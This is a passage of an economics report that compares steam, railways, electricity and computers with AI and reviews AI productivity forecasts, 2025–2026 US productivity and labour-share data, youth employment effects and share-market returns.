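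The growth accounts help explain how the two could move in opposite directions. After 2000, the contribution from making and using IT shrank, and businesses outside the IT industry supplied most of the gains. Companies that sold computers and network equipment had relied on customers increasing their spending by more than a fifth each year. When that growth almost stopped, the sellers' share prices were no longer justified, but the customers still had the equipment and were getting better at using it.

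In June 2000, three months after internet stocks peaked, Jovanovic used the record of the 1920s to predict that the surviving internet companies would more than make up for the failures. Amazon's history supports that prediction. It lost more than 90% of its market value by late 2001 and later became one of the most valuable companies in the world. But investors who chose a survivor did not always earn a good return. Cisco, which made much of the equipment that carried internet traffic, was briefly the world's most valuable company in March 2000. It remained profitable, but its shares did not regain their peak until December 2025.

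## What do the historical cases show when put side by side?

Electricity and computers are the easiest pair to compare because Jovanovic and Rousseau date both by the same rule. An era begins when the technology reaches a 1% share in the median industry and ends when adoption levels off. Electricity reached 1% of horsepower in 1894 and leveled off in about 1929. Computers and software reached 1% of capital in 1971, and computers were still spreading when the data ended in 2003.

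Jovanovic and Rousseau admit that the 1% threshold is a convention. Electricity and computers were both in use before they reached it. Thomas Edison had opened a large power station in New York by 1882, and mainframe computers predicted the winner of the 1952 presidential election.

Computers spread less evenly across sectors than electricity did. By 1975, six of 62 sectors already had more than 5% of their capital in IT, while others had hardly started adopting it before 1985. Relative to consumer prices, the price of electricity fell about 10-fold over the twentieth century, while the price of computers fell about 10,000-fold in 40 years. Yet households bought personal computers no faster than earlier households had connected to the grid, so a steep fall in price does not guarantee quick adoption. Jovanovic and Rousseau suggest that people had to learn to use computers, and that they had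 reason to wait when next year's model would be much cheaper.

In both eras, productivity growth was at first lower than in the preceding decades. It picked up in about 1918 and again in about 1997, roughly 25 years after each era began. The slowdown was deeper in the computer era, but it had begun more than a decade before 1971, so the microprocessor can't have started it. Economists disagree about how much computers added to the slowdown.

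More companies joined and left the stock market during the electricity and computer eras, and more of them merged. New listings surged between 1895 and 1929 and again after 1977. Companies also listed sooner after their founding. Intel took four years and Amazon three, while the drug maker Pfizer, founded in 1849, waited until 1944. This fits the idea that a new technology favours new firms, but industries with more new listings did not adopt electricity or computers significantly more than others. Small companies' shares also gained on large companies' shares no faster in the two eras than at other times, which Jovanovic and Rousseau call puzzling.

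They also expected real interest rates to rise, because people who expect to be richer want to spend sooner and firms want to borrow to invest. The rate on short-term company debt, minus actual inflation, averaged 2.6% in the electricity era and 2.75% from 1971 to 2003, about three percentage points above the average of −0.2% for 1931 to 1970. This gap is weak evidence that technology raised interest rates, because the rate had averaged 7.8% between 1870 and 1893, before electricity spread, and the period from 1931 to 1970 includes the Depression and a world war.

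### Did old or new industries earn more?

Railways made up 63% of the US stock market in 1900 and nearly half of the British one, according to a chapter by Elroy Dimson, Paul Marsh and Mike Staunton for the bank Credit Suisse (2015). Railways are now less than 1% of the US market. *Global Investment Returns Yearbook 2026* (Dimson, Marsh and Staunton, 2026) reports that about 80% of the value of US companies listed in 1900 was in industries that are small or extinct today, and that about 70% of today's companies are in industries that were small or absent then.

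American railway shares returned about 10.1% a year from 1900 to 2014, against 9.6% for the whole market, so an investor who foresaw the railways' decline and avoided them would have earned less than one who held them. An industry's weight in the stock market shrinks when it pays out its profits instead of expanding, and when companies in other industries list their shares, but neither makes its own shareholders poorer.

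Railway investors did need patience, because their shares trailed the market badly until the early 1970s as lorries, cars and airlines took the railways' traffic. The Penn Central railway failed in 1970, in what was then the largest American bankruptcy. By then railway shares were so cheap that deregulation, the closure of surplus lines and rising productivity were enough to produce high returns. Airlines, the newest form of transport in the comparison, did worst.

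Shares in new industries have done both well and badly. British canal shares rose by 140% between 1816 and 1824, then lost more than 70% in the 25 years after the Stockton and Darlington Railway was completed in 1825. US technology shares rose ninefold in the five years to March 2000, then fell by 82%. But someone who bought them in 1995 and held them for 20 years earned 10.5% a year, slightly more than the 9.9% from US shares as a whole.

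Newly listed companies have a poorer record than new industries. In the three years after their first day of trading, American companies that listed between 1980 and 2012 trailed the market by an average of 18.6%. In Britain, £1 kept in companies that had listed within the past three years grew to £20 between 1980 and 2014, while £1 kept in companies listed for more than 20 years grew to £61. The newly listed companies of the 1920s that Jovanovic studied are an exception.

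Hindsight affects all these comparisons, because a list of industries that existed in 1900 leaves out airlines and software, and a list of those that matter today omits the ones that failed. It is safer to conclude that rotation between industries never stops. In an average year since 1900, the best US industry beat the worst by 108 percentage points. Over the whole period, industries with cheap shares beat those with expensive ones. But the best industries in one year also tended to do well the next, so betting against a boom could lose money for some time.

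### How much do innovators keep?

Many new industries disappoint shareholders because customers receive most of the benefit. In a 2004 paper, *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy*, Nordhaus estimated that innovators keep about 2.2% of the value their innovations create. Schumpeterian profits are the profits above a normal return on capital that a firm earns by being first.

Nordhaus used data on American business from 1948 to 2001 to estimate how much of the gain from rising productivity innovators keep. The more they keep, the less prices fall as costs fall. He put their share at about 7% at first, and judged that this extra profit then shrinks by about 20% a year as rivals catch up.

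If an innovation saves $100 a year forever and the discount rate is 9% a year, the saving is worth about $1,111. The innovator gets $7 in the first year, $5.60 in the second and so on, which together are worth about $24, or 2.2% of the total.

The estimate is sensitive to both inputs. If the innovator kept 30% at first and the profit shrank by 10% a year, the share would be 14%. The estimate is also an average across all of business, so it is a poor guide to a company with an unusually strong monopoly. The data end before today's largest technology companies reached their present size. Some productivity growth comes from public research or workers getting better with practice, and no innovator could have charged for it. Even so, the result is in line with Hornbeck and Rotemberg's finding that American railways kept 7% of the yearly benefits they produced in 1890.

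A small share can still make a company very rich, since 2.2% of a trillion dollars is $22 billion. But successes also have to pay for failures. *How Schumpeterian Profits Create a Virtuous Cycle of Innovation* (2026), from ITIF, a Washington technology policy think tank, points out that only 13.8% of drugs entering clinical trials win approval. So each approved drug has to cover the cost of about seven attempts.

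### Do fast-growing countries reward shareholders?

Countries that grow quickly need not have high share returns if customers and workers get most of the benefit. *Economic growth and equity returns* (Ritter, 2005) compared growth in income per person with inflation-adjusted share returns in 16 countries from 1900 to 2002. The correlation was −0.37, so faster-growing countries tended to have slightly lower returns. Shares returned 4.1% a year in Japan, which grew fastest at 2.9%, and 6.7% in South Africa, which grew slowest at 0.9%.

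Ritter's main explanation is that growth often comes from new capital, which belongs to whoever supplied it. Suppose a company earns $100 on 100 shares. It doubles in size by selling another 100 shares and now earns $200. The economy has grown, but each share still earns $1. Competition also passes the gains from technology to customers, and investors tend to pay too much for shares in countries where they expect fast growth.

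The negative sign is not reliable. With only 16 countries, a correlation that strong would turn up by chance about one time in six. Ritter's results for shorter periods, highlighted in Marginal Revolution's *Growth and Stocks Seem Unrelated* (2005), were −0.08 for 19 countries and 0.02 for another 13. For emerging markets, the sign depends on the data used. Ritter's 2012 update, summarised in Alpha Architect's *Is Economic Growth Good for Investors?* (2014), gave −0.41. Hsu, Ritter and colleagues got 0.19 in *What Matters More for Emerging Markets Investors* (2022), and most of the difference came from using the Chinese shares that mainland investors could buy instead of those open to foreigners.

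Returns are more closely related to growth in total GDP than to growth in GDP per person, partly because South Africa's population rose from about 5 million to 58 million. Large companies also earn much of their profit abroad. Overall, a country's long-run growth seems to have given investors almost no information about its share returns.

Hsu and colleagues recommend looking at growth in earnings per share, which had a correlation of 0.54 with returns in emerging markets. This is of limited use to investors, because earnings growth is part of the return and nobody knows it in advance. Investors do know the starting price, and a study summarised by the CFA Institute (2015) found that valuations drove later returns, while future growth mattered little.

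Shareholders can still gain from booms. Dimson and colleagues find that shares and bonds both return more when growth is high and inflation is low. An unexpectedly good year raises prices, but buyers have already paid for growth that everyone expects.

### Four technologies in one table

The table brings together the main results for each technology. Steam and railways refer to Britain, electricity and computers to the United States.

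| | Years to a visible productivity gain | Size of the gain | Jobs and sectors | Market leadership |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steam | About 80 (1769 to 1850) | All uses, including railways and ships, added at most 0.4 percentage points a year | Mills and mines changed first, and factories could gather in cities | Little direct effect, since few mills had listed shares |
| Railways | About 25 (1825 to 1850) | Up to 0.26 points a year, part of steam's 0.4 | Places with stations grew about 40% larger in 40 years, but the national mix of jobs changed much less | Canals lost most of their value, and railways were nearly half the market by 1900 |
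| Electricity | Nearly 40 (1883 to about 1920) | Perhaps half of a 4.4-point acceleration in factories during the 1920s | Farmers' share of men's jobs almost halved from 1910 to 1940, with electricity causing up to a quarter of the fall | General Electric and other new companies rose, and power holding companies collapsed |
| Computers | About 25 (1971 to 1995) | At least half of a 1.5-point acceleration from 1995 to 2004 | Middle-skill jobs fell from 60% to 46% from 1979 to 2012, partly for other reasons | Large old companies slumped in 1973–1974, and Microsoft, Intel and Amazon rose later |

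The wait for productivity gains seems to get shorter with each technology, but that depends on the starting dates. Only steam was clearly slower than the others. Electricity and computers took almost equally long by Jovanovic and Rousseau's 1% rule. If the count starts with the first commercial computers in the early 1950s, computers took more than 40 years, longer than electric motors.

Electricity's gain looks the largest because it covers only factories. If manufacturing was about a quarter of the American economy, a gain of 2.2 points in factories (half of 4.4) comes to roughly 0.55 points nationally. That is broadly similar to the figures for steam and computers, and far below the several points a year that the most dramatic AI scenarios require.

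Small yearly gains add up. By Crafts's estimates, steam in all its uses raised British output per worker by about 28% between 1830 and 1910. By the estimates of Byrne, Oliner and Sichel, making and using IT raised American output per hour by about 42% between 1974 and 2012. About three-fifths of that gain came before 1995 or after 2004, when IT seemed to be doing little for growth. *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (Crafts, 2001) applied the same method to steam, electricity and IT and found that IT's contribution was already relatively large before 1995. Like Oliner and Sichel, Crafts thought economists had expected too much too soon.

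Share prices and productivity did not move in a consistent order. Canal shares began to fall about 25 years before railways raised productivity much, and shares in large American companies slumped two decades before computers had a similar effect. Railway shares crashed shortly before the best years for productivity, while the crash of 1929 came at the end of electricity's best decade for productivity. A boom or crash in technology shares is therefore a poor guide to when productivity will rise.

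### Did any of them raise growth permanently?

Computers did not bring a lasting rise in American productivity growth, which fell back after about 2004 to its rate before 1995. Electricity is harder to judge. The fast growth of the 1920s began a strong period that lasted into the 1970s, but income per person has kept to a trend of about 2% a year for 150 years.

A steady trend does not prove that these technologies were unimportant, because growth might have slowed without them, as in Jones's "business as usual" case.

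The Industrial Revolution is the best candidate for a permanent rise in growth, since industrial economies never returned to their old, slower pace. But steam accounts for only a little over a third of Britain's acceleration. Crafts (2021) argues that the essence of the Industrial Revolution was the "invention of a new method of invention", which sped up technological progress in the long run. The strongest precedent for a lasting acceleration is therefore a change in how people made discoveries. Kishtainy thinks AI is probably both a general-purpose technology and a new method of invention. If so, the four rows of the table could understate AI's effect.

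### How far does the record apply to AI?

Four cases are very few, and they are not independent, since railways ran on steam and computers run on electricity. The results also depend on the country. Ristuccia and Solomou found no statistically significant acceleration in German factories, so a table based on Germany would show a much weaker result for electricity.

Historians also choose technologies that succeeded. In the 1950s many people expected nuclear power to transform industry, so a table made then might have included it. Leaving out such disappointments makes the average gain look larger and more certain than it did at the time.

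AI may also differ from all four. It reaches users through computers and networks they already have, so it could spread without the decades of construction that railways and power lines needed. Firms would still have to reorganise their work, which was the slow part of electrification.

More importantly, each earlier technology left much necessary work that only people could do, and workers eventually shared in the gains. Garfinkel (2023) accepts in *The impact of artificial intelligence* that general-purpose technologies usually transform societies gradually, but argues that AI could become a "revolutionary technology" if it ultimately replaces human labour. Ritter's and Nordhaus's findings would then be less reliable too, because both come from economies where firms had to compete for workers as well as customers.

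## How much productivity growth is AI expected to bring, and how much has appeared?

Forecasts of how much AI will add to annual productivity growth over about a decade range from less than 0.1 to almost 2 percentage points. Many of them are calculated by multiplying the same few factors, with different values.

### Acemoglu's calculation

Daron Acemoglu, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a Nobel laureate, published the best-known version in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024). He starts from Hulten's rule that a saving in one part of the economy raises total factor productivity (TFP) in proportion to that part's weight. The gain over ten years is then

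$$\text{TFP gain} = \text{share of tasks exposed} \times \text{share worth automating} \times \text{labour saved} \times \text{labour's share of costs}$$

Acemoglu estimates that 19.9% of tasks, weighted by wages, are exposed to AI. He builds on a 2023 study by Tyna Eloundou and colleagues, who rated which job tasks a language model could help people finish in half the time.

He assumes that businesses will find it worthwhile to automate 23% of those tasks within ten years, or 4.6% of all tasks. The 23% comes from research by Maja Svanberg and colleagues on computer vision, such as a camera system that checks a bakery's ingredients. They compared the cost of building each system with the wages it would save.

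To estimate how much labour AI saves on the tasks it takes on, Acemoglu averages two experiments. In one, people finished writing assignments in 40% less time, and in the other, customer service staff resolved 14% more problems an hour. The average of 27% lowers total costs by about 14%, because labour makes up only a little over half of costs in the affected industries.

Multiplying everything gives

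$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.535 \approx 0.0066$$

TFP would therefore be 0.66% higher after ten years, adding less than 0.07 percentage points to annual growth. Acemoglu lowers the ten-year figure to 0.53% because he expects smaller savings on tasks that have no clear measure of success, such as diagnosing a persistent cough. GDP would rise by about 1%, because companies would also invest more.

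The 23%, the share of exposed tasks worth automating, is the easiest number to dispute, because a bakery has to pay engineers to build and install a camera system, while an office can subscribe to an existing language model. But even if businesses automated every exposed task, the gain would be only 2.9% over ten years, or 0.3 percentage points a year, so a large forecast also needs more exposed tasks or larger savings. Raising exposure to 40%, the share worth automating to 50% and the labour saving to 40% gives 4.3% over ten years, or about 0.4 points a year. That is more than six times Acemoglu's result, though none of the three changes looks extreme by itself.

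The formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. Acemoglu doubts these will matter much within ten years, but his critics reasonably argue that they are the main reasons to expect a great deal from AI. The estimate could also be too high, because the experiments covered tasks that suit AI well, and the average exposed task may save less than 27%.

### What other forecasters change

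Francesco Filippucci, Peter Gal and Matthias Schief made a similar calculation for the OECD, a research organisation funded by mostly rich countries, in *Miracle or Myth?* (2024). They kept 23% adoption as their slow case and used 40%, roughly the pace of earlier digital technologies, as their fast one. They also assumed savings of about 30% and, in their more optimistic scenarios, that AI could handle more tasks when connected to other software. Their TFP estimates were four to nine times Acemoglu's.

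The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, changed two inputs in a 2025 forecast. It estimated that AI could substantially affect work that produces about 40% of GDP, and that labour savings would grow from 25% to 40% over the coming decades. Because adoption is gradual, the forecast has productivity only 1.5% higher by 2035. The boost to annual growth peaks at 0.2 percentage points in the early 2030s, then nearly disappears because most businesses that can use AI will have adopted it.

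In *AI and Growth* (2024), Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel put a range of published estimates into Acemoglu's formula. The results ran from 0.07 to 1.24 percentage points of productivity growth a year, with a median of 0.68. This range is probably the best measure of how much the formula's result depends on the estimates used.

One of the highest estimates comes from Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic. They had its model Claude estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 of its conversations would have taken without AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%, and they calculated that universal use over ten years would add 1.8 percentage points a year to productivity growth. In January 2026, Anthropic lowered this to between 1.0 and 1.2 points to account for tasks Claude failed. Even the lower figure may be too high for today's models, because people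 choose to use chatbots for tasks they do well, and the conversations don't show the time people spend checking the answers.

| Forecast | Published | Points added a year | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu | 2024 | 0.05 to 0.07 | TFP |
| Congressional Budget Office (CBO) | February 2026 | About 0.1 | TFP |
| Penn Wharton | September 2025 | 0.15 on average to 2035 | Productivity |
| OECD | November 2024 | 0.25 to 0.6 | TFP |
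| OECD | November 2024 | 0.4 to 0.9 | Output per hour |
| Aghion and Bunel | 2024 | 0.07 to 1.24 | TFP |
| Anthropic, revised | January 2026 | 1.0 to 1.2 | Output per hour |
| Goldman Sachs | 2023 | Just under 1.5 | Output per hour |

Multiplying a TFP figure by about 1.5 makes it comparable with output per hour. Acemoglu's estimate then becomes about 0.1 points a year.

Every forecast in the table predates most of the AI models released in 2026, and the exposure ratings behind Acemoglu's number were based on a model from early 2023. More recent estimates still vary. The Federal Reserve papers of 2026 forecast slow gains, while the modest and substantial scenarios of Korinek, Jones and colleagues average about 0.4 and 2 percentage points of GDP growth a year over four years.

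### The latest official figures

In the third quarter of 2026, output per hour in American businesses outside farming grew at an annual rate of 4.9%, according to Reuters' *US third-quarter worker productivity revised sharply higher* (2026). The Bureau of Labor Statistics first published 3.6%, then raised the figure on 8 December after new data lifted GDP growth for the quarter from 3.4% to 4.3%. It also raised its figure for productivity growth over the whole year from 2.1% to 2.4%.

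A single strong quarter supplied much of that yearly gain. Output per hour grew by 2.4% over four quarters but at a 4.9% annual rate in the last one, so the other three must have averaged about 1.6%, close to the pace of the 2010s.

The bureau also revised its second-quarter figure, from the 1.4% that Newsroom America reported in August to 2.1% by November, because output had grown faster than it first estimated. The revision raised the estimated level of output per hour by a little under 0.2%, which is more than Acemoglu estimates AI would add in a whole year.

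The annual figures are steadier. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) gives these average annual growth rates, in per cent, for private businesses outside farming.

| Period | Output per hour | TFP | Capital per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 2.2 | 0.9 | 2.9 |
| 2000–2007 | 2.7 | 1.3 | 3.4 |
| 2007–2019 | 1.5 | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| 2019–2025 | 2.2 | 1.0 | 2.2 |
| 2024 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
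| 2025 | 2.2 | 0.8 | 2.3 |

Annual productivity growth is 0.7 percentage points faster than in the 2010s, and faster TFP growth accounts for more than half of the increase. But the recent pace only matches the average for the 1990s and is slower than in 2000–2007. The period of faster growth also begins three years before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so AI cannot have started it.

TFP is harder to reconcile with the view that AI is already transforming production. Its growth fell by almost half in 2025, to slightly below its average of 0.9% since 1987, even though far more people were using AI at work that year. One preliminary annual figure is weak evidence, and the J-curve predicts low measured TFP while companies reorganise. Still, if using AI raised TFP a lot in 2025, something else must have lowered it in the same year.

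### Building data centres and using AI

Data centres first affect the economy through construction and equipment orders, which raise spending and employment. Jason Furman, an economist at Harvard, calculated that investment in information-processing equipment and software accounted for 92% of US GDP growth in the first half of 2025. Jan Hatzius, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, later said that AI investment had contributed "basically zero" to growth that year.

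Furman compared investment spending with GDP growth without subtracting imports, while Hatzius subtracted the foreign chips and servers that made up much of the spending. Furman also pointed out that without the AI boom, interest rates and electricity prices would probably have been lower, and other industries would then have invested more. His 92% therefore describes where spending grew but doesn't measure how much smaller the economy would have been. Soto, Thieu and Allen estimate 0.73 points of growth for early 2026, which lies between Furman's and Hatzius's figures.

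These numbers don't measure productivity. If the equipment itself is raising productivity, capital per hour worked should be growing faster. It grew by 2.3% in 2025, half a percentage point faster than the 2007–2019 average. Capital makes up a little over a third of costs, so the extra half point accounts for less than 0.2 points of productivity growth.

The Bureau of Labor Statistics attributes 0.9 percentage points of 2025's 2.2% growth in output per hour to capital per hour, down from 1.1 points in 2024. It attributes 0.4 points to changes in workers' age, education and sex, and 0.8 to total factor productivity (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). So the data so far do not support the idea that data centres alone explain the faster productivity growth, although data centres can explain much of the spending.

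The bureau's figure for capital could be too low. Its first estimate for a year uses six broad types of asset, while the final version uses 90. A chip that lasts five years does more work each year, per dollar of its price, than a machine that lasts 20, and the broad categories can obscure that difference. The most recent detailed data cover 2024, when information-processing equipment added only 0.3 points to the 2.7% growth in total capital, and research and software contributed far more. A second wave of data centres has opened since, so the detailed figures for 2025 and 2026 could be quite different.

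The gain from using AI should appear mainly as TFP growth in the industries that buy it. American business TFP grew 0.8% in 2025, but that figure also includes every other improvement, such as better warehouses and management. Unless something else lowered TFP, the gain from using AI was at most 0.8%.

### How widely the gains spread in 2025

TFP rose in only 7 of 19 major industries in 2025, led by wholesale trade, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics data published on 20 November and reported by Targeted News Service. In 2024 it rose in 13 of 21, according to the bureau's *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries* (2025). The two lists of industries differ, so the counts are not strictly comparable, but a fall from 62% to 37% in the share of industries with rising TFP is hard to reconcile with productivity gains spreading quickly across industries.

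Output per hour rose more widely than TFP, though very unevenly. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity* page has these counts for 2025.

| Industries | Number with rising output per hour | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Wholesale and retail trade | 35 of 46 | 76% |
| Selected services | 15 of 30 | 50% |
| Manufacturing and mining | 41 of 85 | 48% |

Wholesalers' output per hour grew by 4.4% and retailers' by 2.9%, and both sectors produced more with fewer hours. Wholesale and retail trade also led the productivity acceleration of the late 1990s, when Wal-Mart's competitors copied its methods. AI may have helped these firms forecast demand and manage stock, but there are other explanations. For example, importers rushed to bring in goods before new tariffs in early 2025, and a wholesaler can sell the extra stock without hiring many people.

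In manufacturing and mining, output fell in 66 of the 85 industries. Productivity rose in 41, but in some of those it rose only because hours fell faster than output. This kind of productivity growth has little to do with new technology, and it can't continue for long.

The data for earlier years are more encouraging for AI. TFP contributed 0.3 percentage points more to annual output growth in 2019–2024 than in 2007–2019, and professional and technical services, which include law firms and consultants, supplied 0.2 points of that increase. These are among the businesses where language models can do the most work, so the increase is consistent with Highfill and Samuels's finding that heavy users of AI improved faster than other industries. But the 2019–2024 period includes years both before and after ChatGPT's release. Remote work could also explain some of the gain, since it suits lawyers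 and consultants better than it suits shops or factories.

Productivity has recently grown fastest in the information sector, which covers publishing, broadcasting, telecoms and data processing. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, output per worker rose by 13.7% in the sector and 2.2% in the whole economy, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Early signs of AI-driven productivity growth in the information sector* (2026). The averages since 2010 had been 7.7% and 1.2%.

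This sector employs 1.8% of workers but produces roughly 7% of national output, because each of its workers produces about four times as much as the average worker. If it grew six points faster than usual, it would add about 0.4 points to national productivity growth, nearly half of the difference between 2.2% and 1.2%.

The St. Louis Fed economists call an early productivity gain from AI "possible", and that caution seems justified. A data centre holds billions of dollars' worth of equipment and employs few people, so opening more of them raises output per worker even if nobody works better. The sector that includes data centres also includes many of the companies that sell AI, so its growth looks more like a narrow gain among AI's producers than a broad gain among its users.

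### Economists who credit AI, and other explanations

Erik Brynjolfsson, a Stanford economist who helped develop the J-curve, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that productivity gains from AI had become visible. New payroll data showed that businesses employed fewer people in 2025 than officials had thought, while output seemed strong. He estimated that productivity grew by about 2.7% that year, nearly twice the average of the previous decade, and took this as a sign that companies were starting to benefit from their earlier investment in AI.

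Output in the last quarter of 2025 turned out weaker than it had looked when Brynjolfsson wrote. The official figure for productivity growth that year was 2.1%, according to the release reprinted in Used Car News. That removes roughly half of the acceleration he described, but his explanation could still account for the rest.

Surveys of workers give some support to his view. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed Americans about the time generative AI saves them, and in late 2025 estimated the total at 1.6% of all working hours. If people used that time to produce more, AI could have raised output per hour by up to 1.3% since ChatGPT appeared, or nearly half a percentage point a year. This estimate depends on workers judging their own savings correctly. In an experiment with tools from early 2025, the research group METR found that experienced programmers believed AI had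 made them about 20% faster when it had made them 19% slower. The tools have improved a lot since, but people may still be poor judges of the time they save.

The Congressional Research Service's *Productivity Growth* points to two other possible explanations that date from the pandemic, remote work and the increase in new businesses since 2020. New companies can raise productivity when they bring better methods or take customers from less efficient firms. Remote work could let companies save on offices and hire from a wider area, but economists disagree about whether it raised productivity and whether any effect would last. Both fit the timing better than AI does, because productivity growth picked up before most people had used a chatbot.

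*Q1 2026*, an analysis on a British productivity research website, puts trend growth in US productivity at 2.5%, up from less than 2% between 2009 and 2019. It also says immigration may have distorted the count of hours in the data. Many employers include unauthorised immigrants in the headcount they report to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, but leave them out of unemployment insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The bureau uses those records to correct its survey once a year, and the correction can remove people who are still working from the count.

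If the correction wrongly removes an extra 400,000 workers from a total of 135 million, measured hours will be 0.3% too low and productivity growth for that year will be 0.3 percentage points too high. The error affects growth only while the number of wrongly removed workers is rising. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the error, but it could plausibly be as large as the gain most forecasters expect from AI.

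### Why faster tasks may not mean more output

Software development is the work that AI has changed most, and it shows unusually clearly how much of a gain on tasks reaches the finished product. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, and that downloads did not rise to match (reported by MIT Sloan in *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026).

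Much of the gap could come from the other work that a release requires. Someone has to decide what to build, review the code, test it and fix what breaks. Suppose writing code takes 36% of the effort behind a release. If programmers write 2.8 times as fast and everything else takes as long as before, the effort per release falls to

$$0.64 + \frac{0.36}{2.8} \approx 0.77$$

of its old level. The same team can then finish 30% more releases. This is the bottleneck argument in miniature.

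Bottlenecks inside the team can't explain flat downloads. If people download no more software, the additional releases mostly compete for the same users or serve small groups who value them less. Coding activity is also an imperfect measure of work, because AI tends to write longer programs and a developer can divide one change into several. A company might still benefit from new software it uses internally, which wouldn't appear in download counts.

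The time saved on a task is therefore a poor guide to the gain in economic output. Forecasts that begin with tasks usually assume that the whole saving reaches customers as lower costs. If only a sixth of it does, based on dividing 30% by 180%, even the revised Anthropic estimate falls to about 0.2 percentage points a year. But coding is an extreme case, and teams are still reorganizing their work around a tool that keeps changing.

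Evidence from Denmark also suggests that not all of the time saved with AI turns into economic gains. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, 2025) linked surveys of 25,000 workers to official records of their pay and hours. People who used chatbots saved about 3% of their time on average, with no detectable effect on earnings or hours. Some spent time on new tasks that AI had created, such as checking its answers or watching for students who used it to cheat. The data end in 2024, before companies had AI agents that could carry out long tasks with little supervision.

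### Jobs and young workers

US employers added an average of only 63,000 jobs a month in the third quarter of 2026 and cut jobs in November, although output was growing strongly. Reuters suggests that higher productivity could explain the slow hiring. Lower immigration would also slow hiring by reducing the number of people looking for work. Layoffs, however, were little changed in September at 1.6 million, and job openings rose to 7.5 million, according to Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026).

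If AI is replacing workers, the effect may appear first among people companies have not yet hired. Junior staff often do routine work that language models handle well, while experienced staff know things that aren't written down. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) find in *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young...* that employment of Americans aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI is 19% below that of their peers.

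An earlier version of this research, from 2025, used records from ADP, which runs payroll for millions of workers. It compared more and less exposed jobs within the same firm, so a general slump at one employer could not produce the result. The decline was concentrated in jobs where AI does tasks for people, with no similar decline where it mainly assists them. That pattern is hard to explain without AI. But companies had hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and rising interest rates just before ChatGPT appeared hurt technology firms more than most.

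*Generative AI: the first changes in the labour market are affecting young people* (Banque de France, 2026) reports a similar pattern in French hiring, with permanent hiring of young people falling more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but finds no discernible fall in total headcount. Hiring can fall for several years without a clear drop in headcount because new recruits make up a small part of a company's staff. If a firm with 1,000 employees normally hires 50 graduates a year and now hires 40, its headcount is only 1% lower after the first year, and it can offset even that by keeping older staff longer.

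Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially reduced hiring, according to Head Topics in *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* (2026). Canadian employers hired fewer young people even in jobs with little exposure to AI. This is the most important objection to the American result, because it shows that a weak market for young workers can have causes other than AI. But it doesn't refute a comparison within firms, and Canada may have adopted AI at a different pace.

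Judging by the three studies together, AI has probably had a modest effect on young people in exposed jobs, at least in the United States. The studies give little support to the claim that AI has reduced overall employment.

A fall in young people's employment can also affect the productivity figures. When a company hires fewer beginners, its average employee becomes more experienced, and the official accounts record the resulting productivity gain under workforce composition. Composition added 0.4 points in 2025, slightly more than in 2024. That figure includes part of AI's effect, which would then be missing from TFP, only if fewer young people are employed because AI does their work.

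### The labour share

Workers' share of output in American nonfarm businesses was 53.8% in the last quarter of 2025, the lowest since the series began in 1947 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026). It had fallen to 53.0% by the third quarter of 2026, according to the bureau's first estimate, reported by Times of Oman. The December revision raised output without much change in the estimated growth of hourly pay, so the true share is probably lower.

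Workers received about 80 cents less of every $100 that businesses produced than they had nine months earlier. Their hourly pay still rose by 1.0% over the year after inflation, but output per hour rose more than twice as fast.

In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, labour's share of income across the whole economy falls by nearly four percentage points a year. The official series, which covers only part of the economy, has recently fallen by about one point a year. That decline is fast by historical standards and would matter a great deal if it continued.

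AI is only one possible cause of the latest fall in the labour share, which was already declining long before generative AI existed. The share also tends to fall when output jumps, because employers adjust pay slowly. If wages catch up in 2027, the latest fall will look like part of an ordinary cycle. A further fall during steady growth would be stronger evidence of a lasting shift towards profits.

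### Which size of change fits the data?

Productivity grew 2.4% over the latest year, about 0.9 percentage points faster than its 2007–2019 average. If AI caused the whole speedup and the pace lasted a decade, the result would be an ordinary technology boom like the one that began in 1995. If the cause is instead a strong quarter, a missing group of workers or a one-time adjustment after the pandemic, growth will return to its old rate. The data fit a temporary rise at least as well as the start of a boom, and AI's contribution is still uncertain in either case.

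These figures show no sign of a new growth regime. Output per hour has grown faster than this for whole decades, and TFP growth in 2025 was below its long-run average. The low labour share and the weak position of young people in jobs exposed to AI would fit a much larger change, but each also has an ordinary explanation.

National data can't soon show how much AI has raised productivity growth, because annual growth varies too much. If it typically varies by 1.2 percentage points around its trend, the average of $n$ years has a margin of error of about $2 \times 1.2/\sqrt{n}$ points. Detecting a one-point rise in the trend then takes about six years of data, and generative AI has been in wide use for four. Detecting the 0.1-point rise in annual growth that Acemoglu's estimate implies would take more than 500 years, so testing his forecast will require data on individual companies.

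Industry figures could show sooner whether AI's users are becoming more productive. If they are, total factor productivity (TFP) should rise in more than 7 of 19 industries in 2026, including banking, insurance and professional services, and it should keep rising when spending on data centres slows. The first national TFP estimate for 2026 should appear in the spring of 2027, and the industry breakdown several months later.

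## What do share and bond prices say about AI so far?

Cheaply priced US shares are beating expensive ones by more in 2026 than in any year since 2000. The Russell 1000 Value index, which tracks the cheaper shares among large US companies, returned 23.7% through November, including dividends, while the matching Growth index lost 5.5%. These figures come from a Bank of America comparison going back to 1979, reported in *Warren Buffett, the king of value investing* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Value has led by 29 percentage points in only one other year since 1979. That was 2000, after growth had led by 23 points in 1998 and 26 in 1999.

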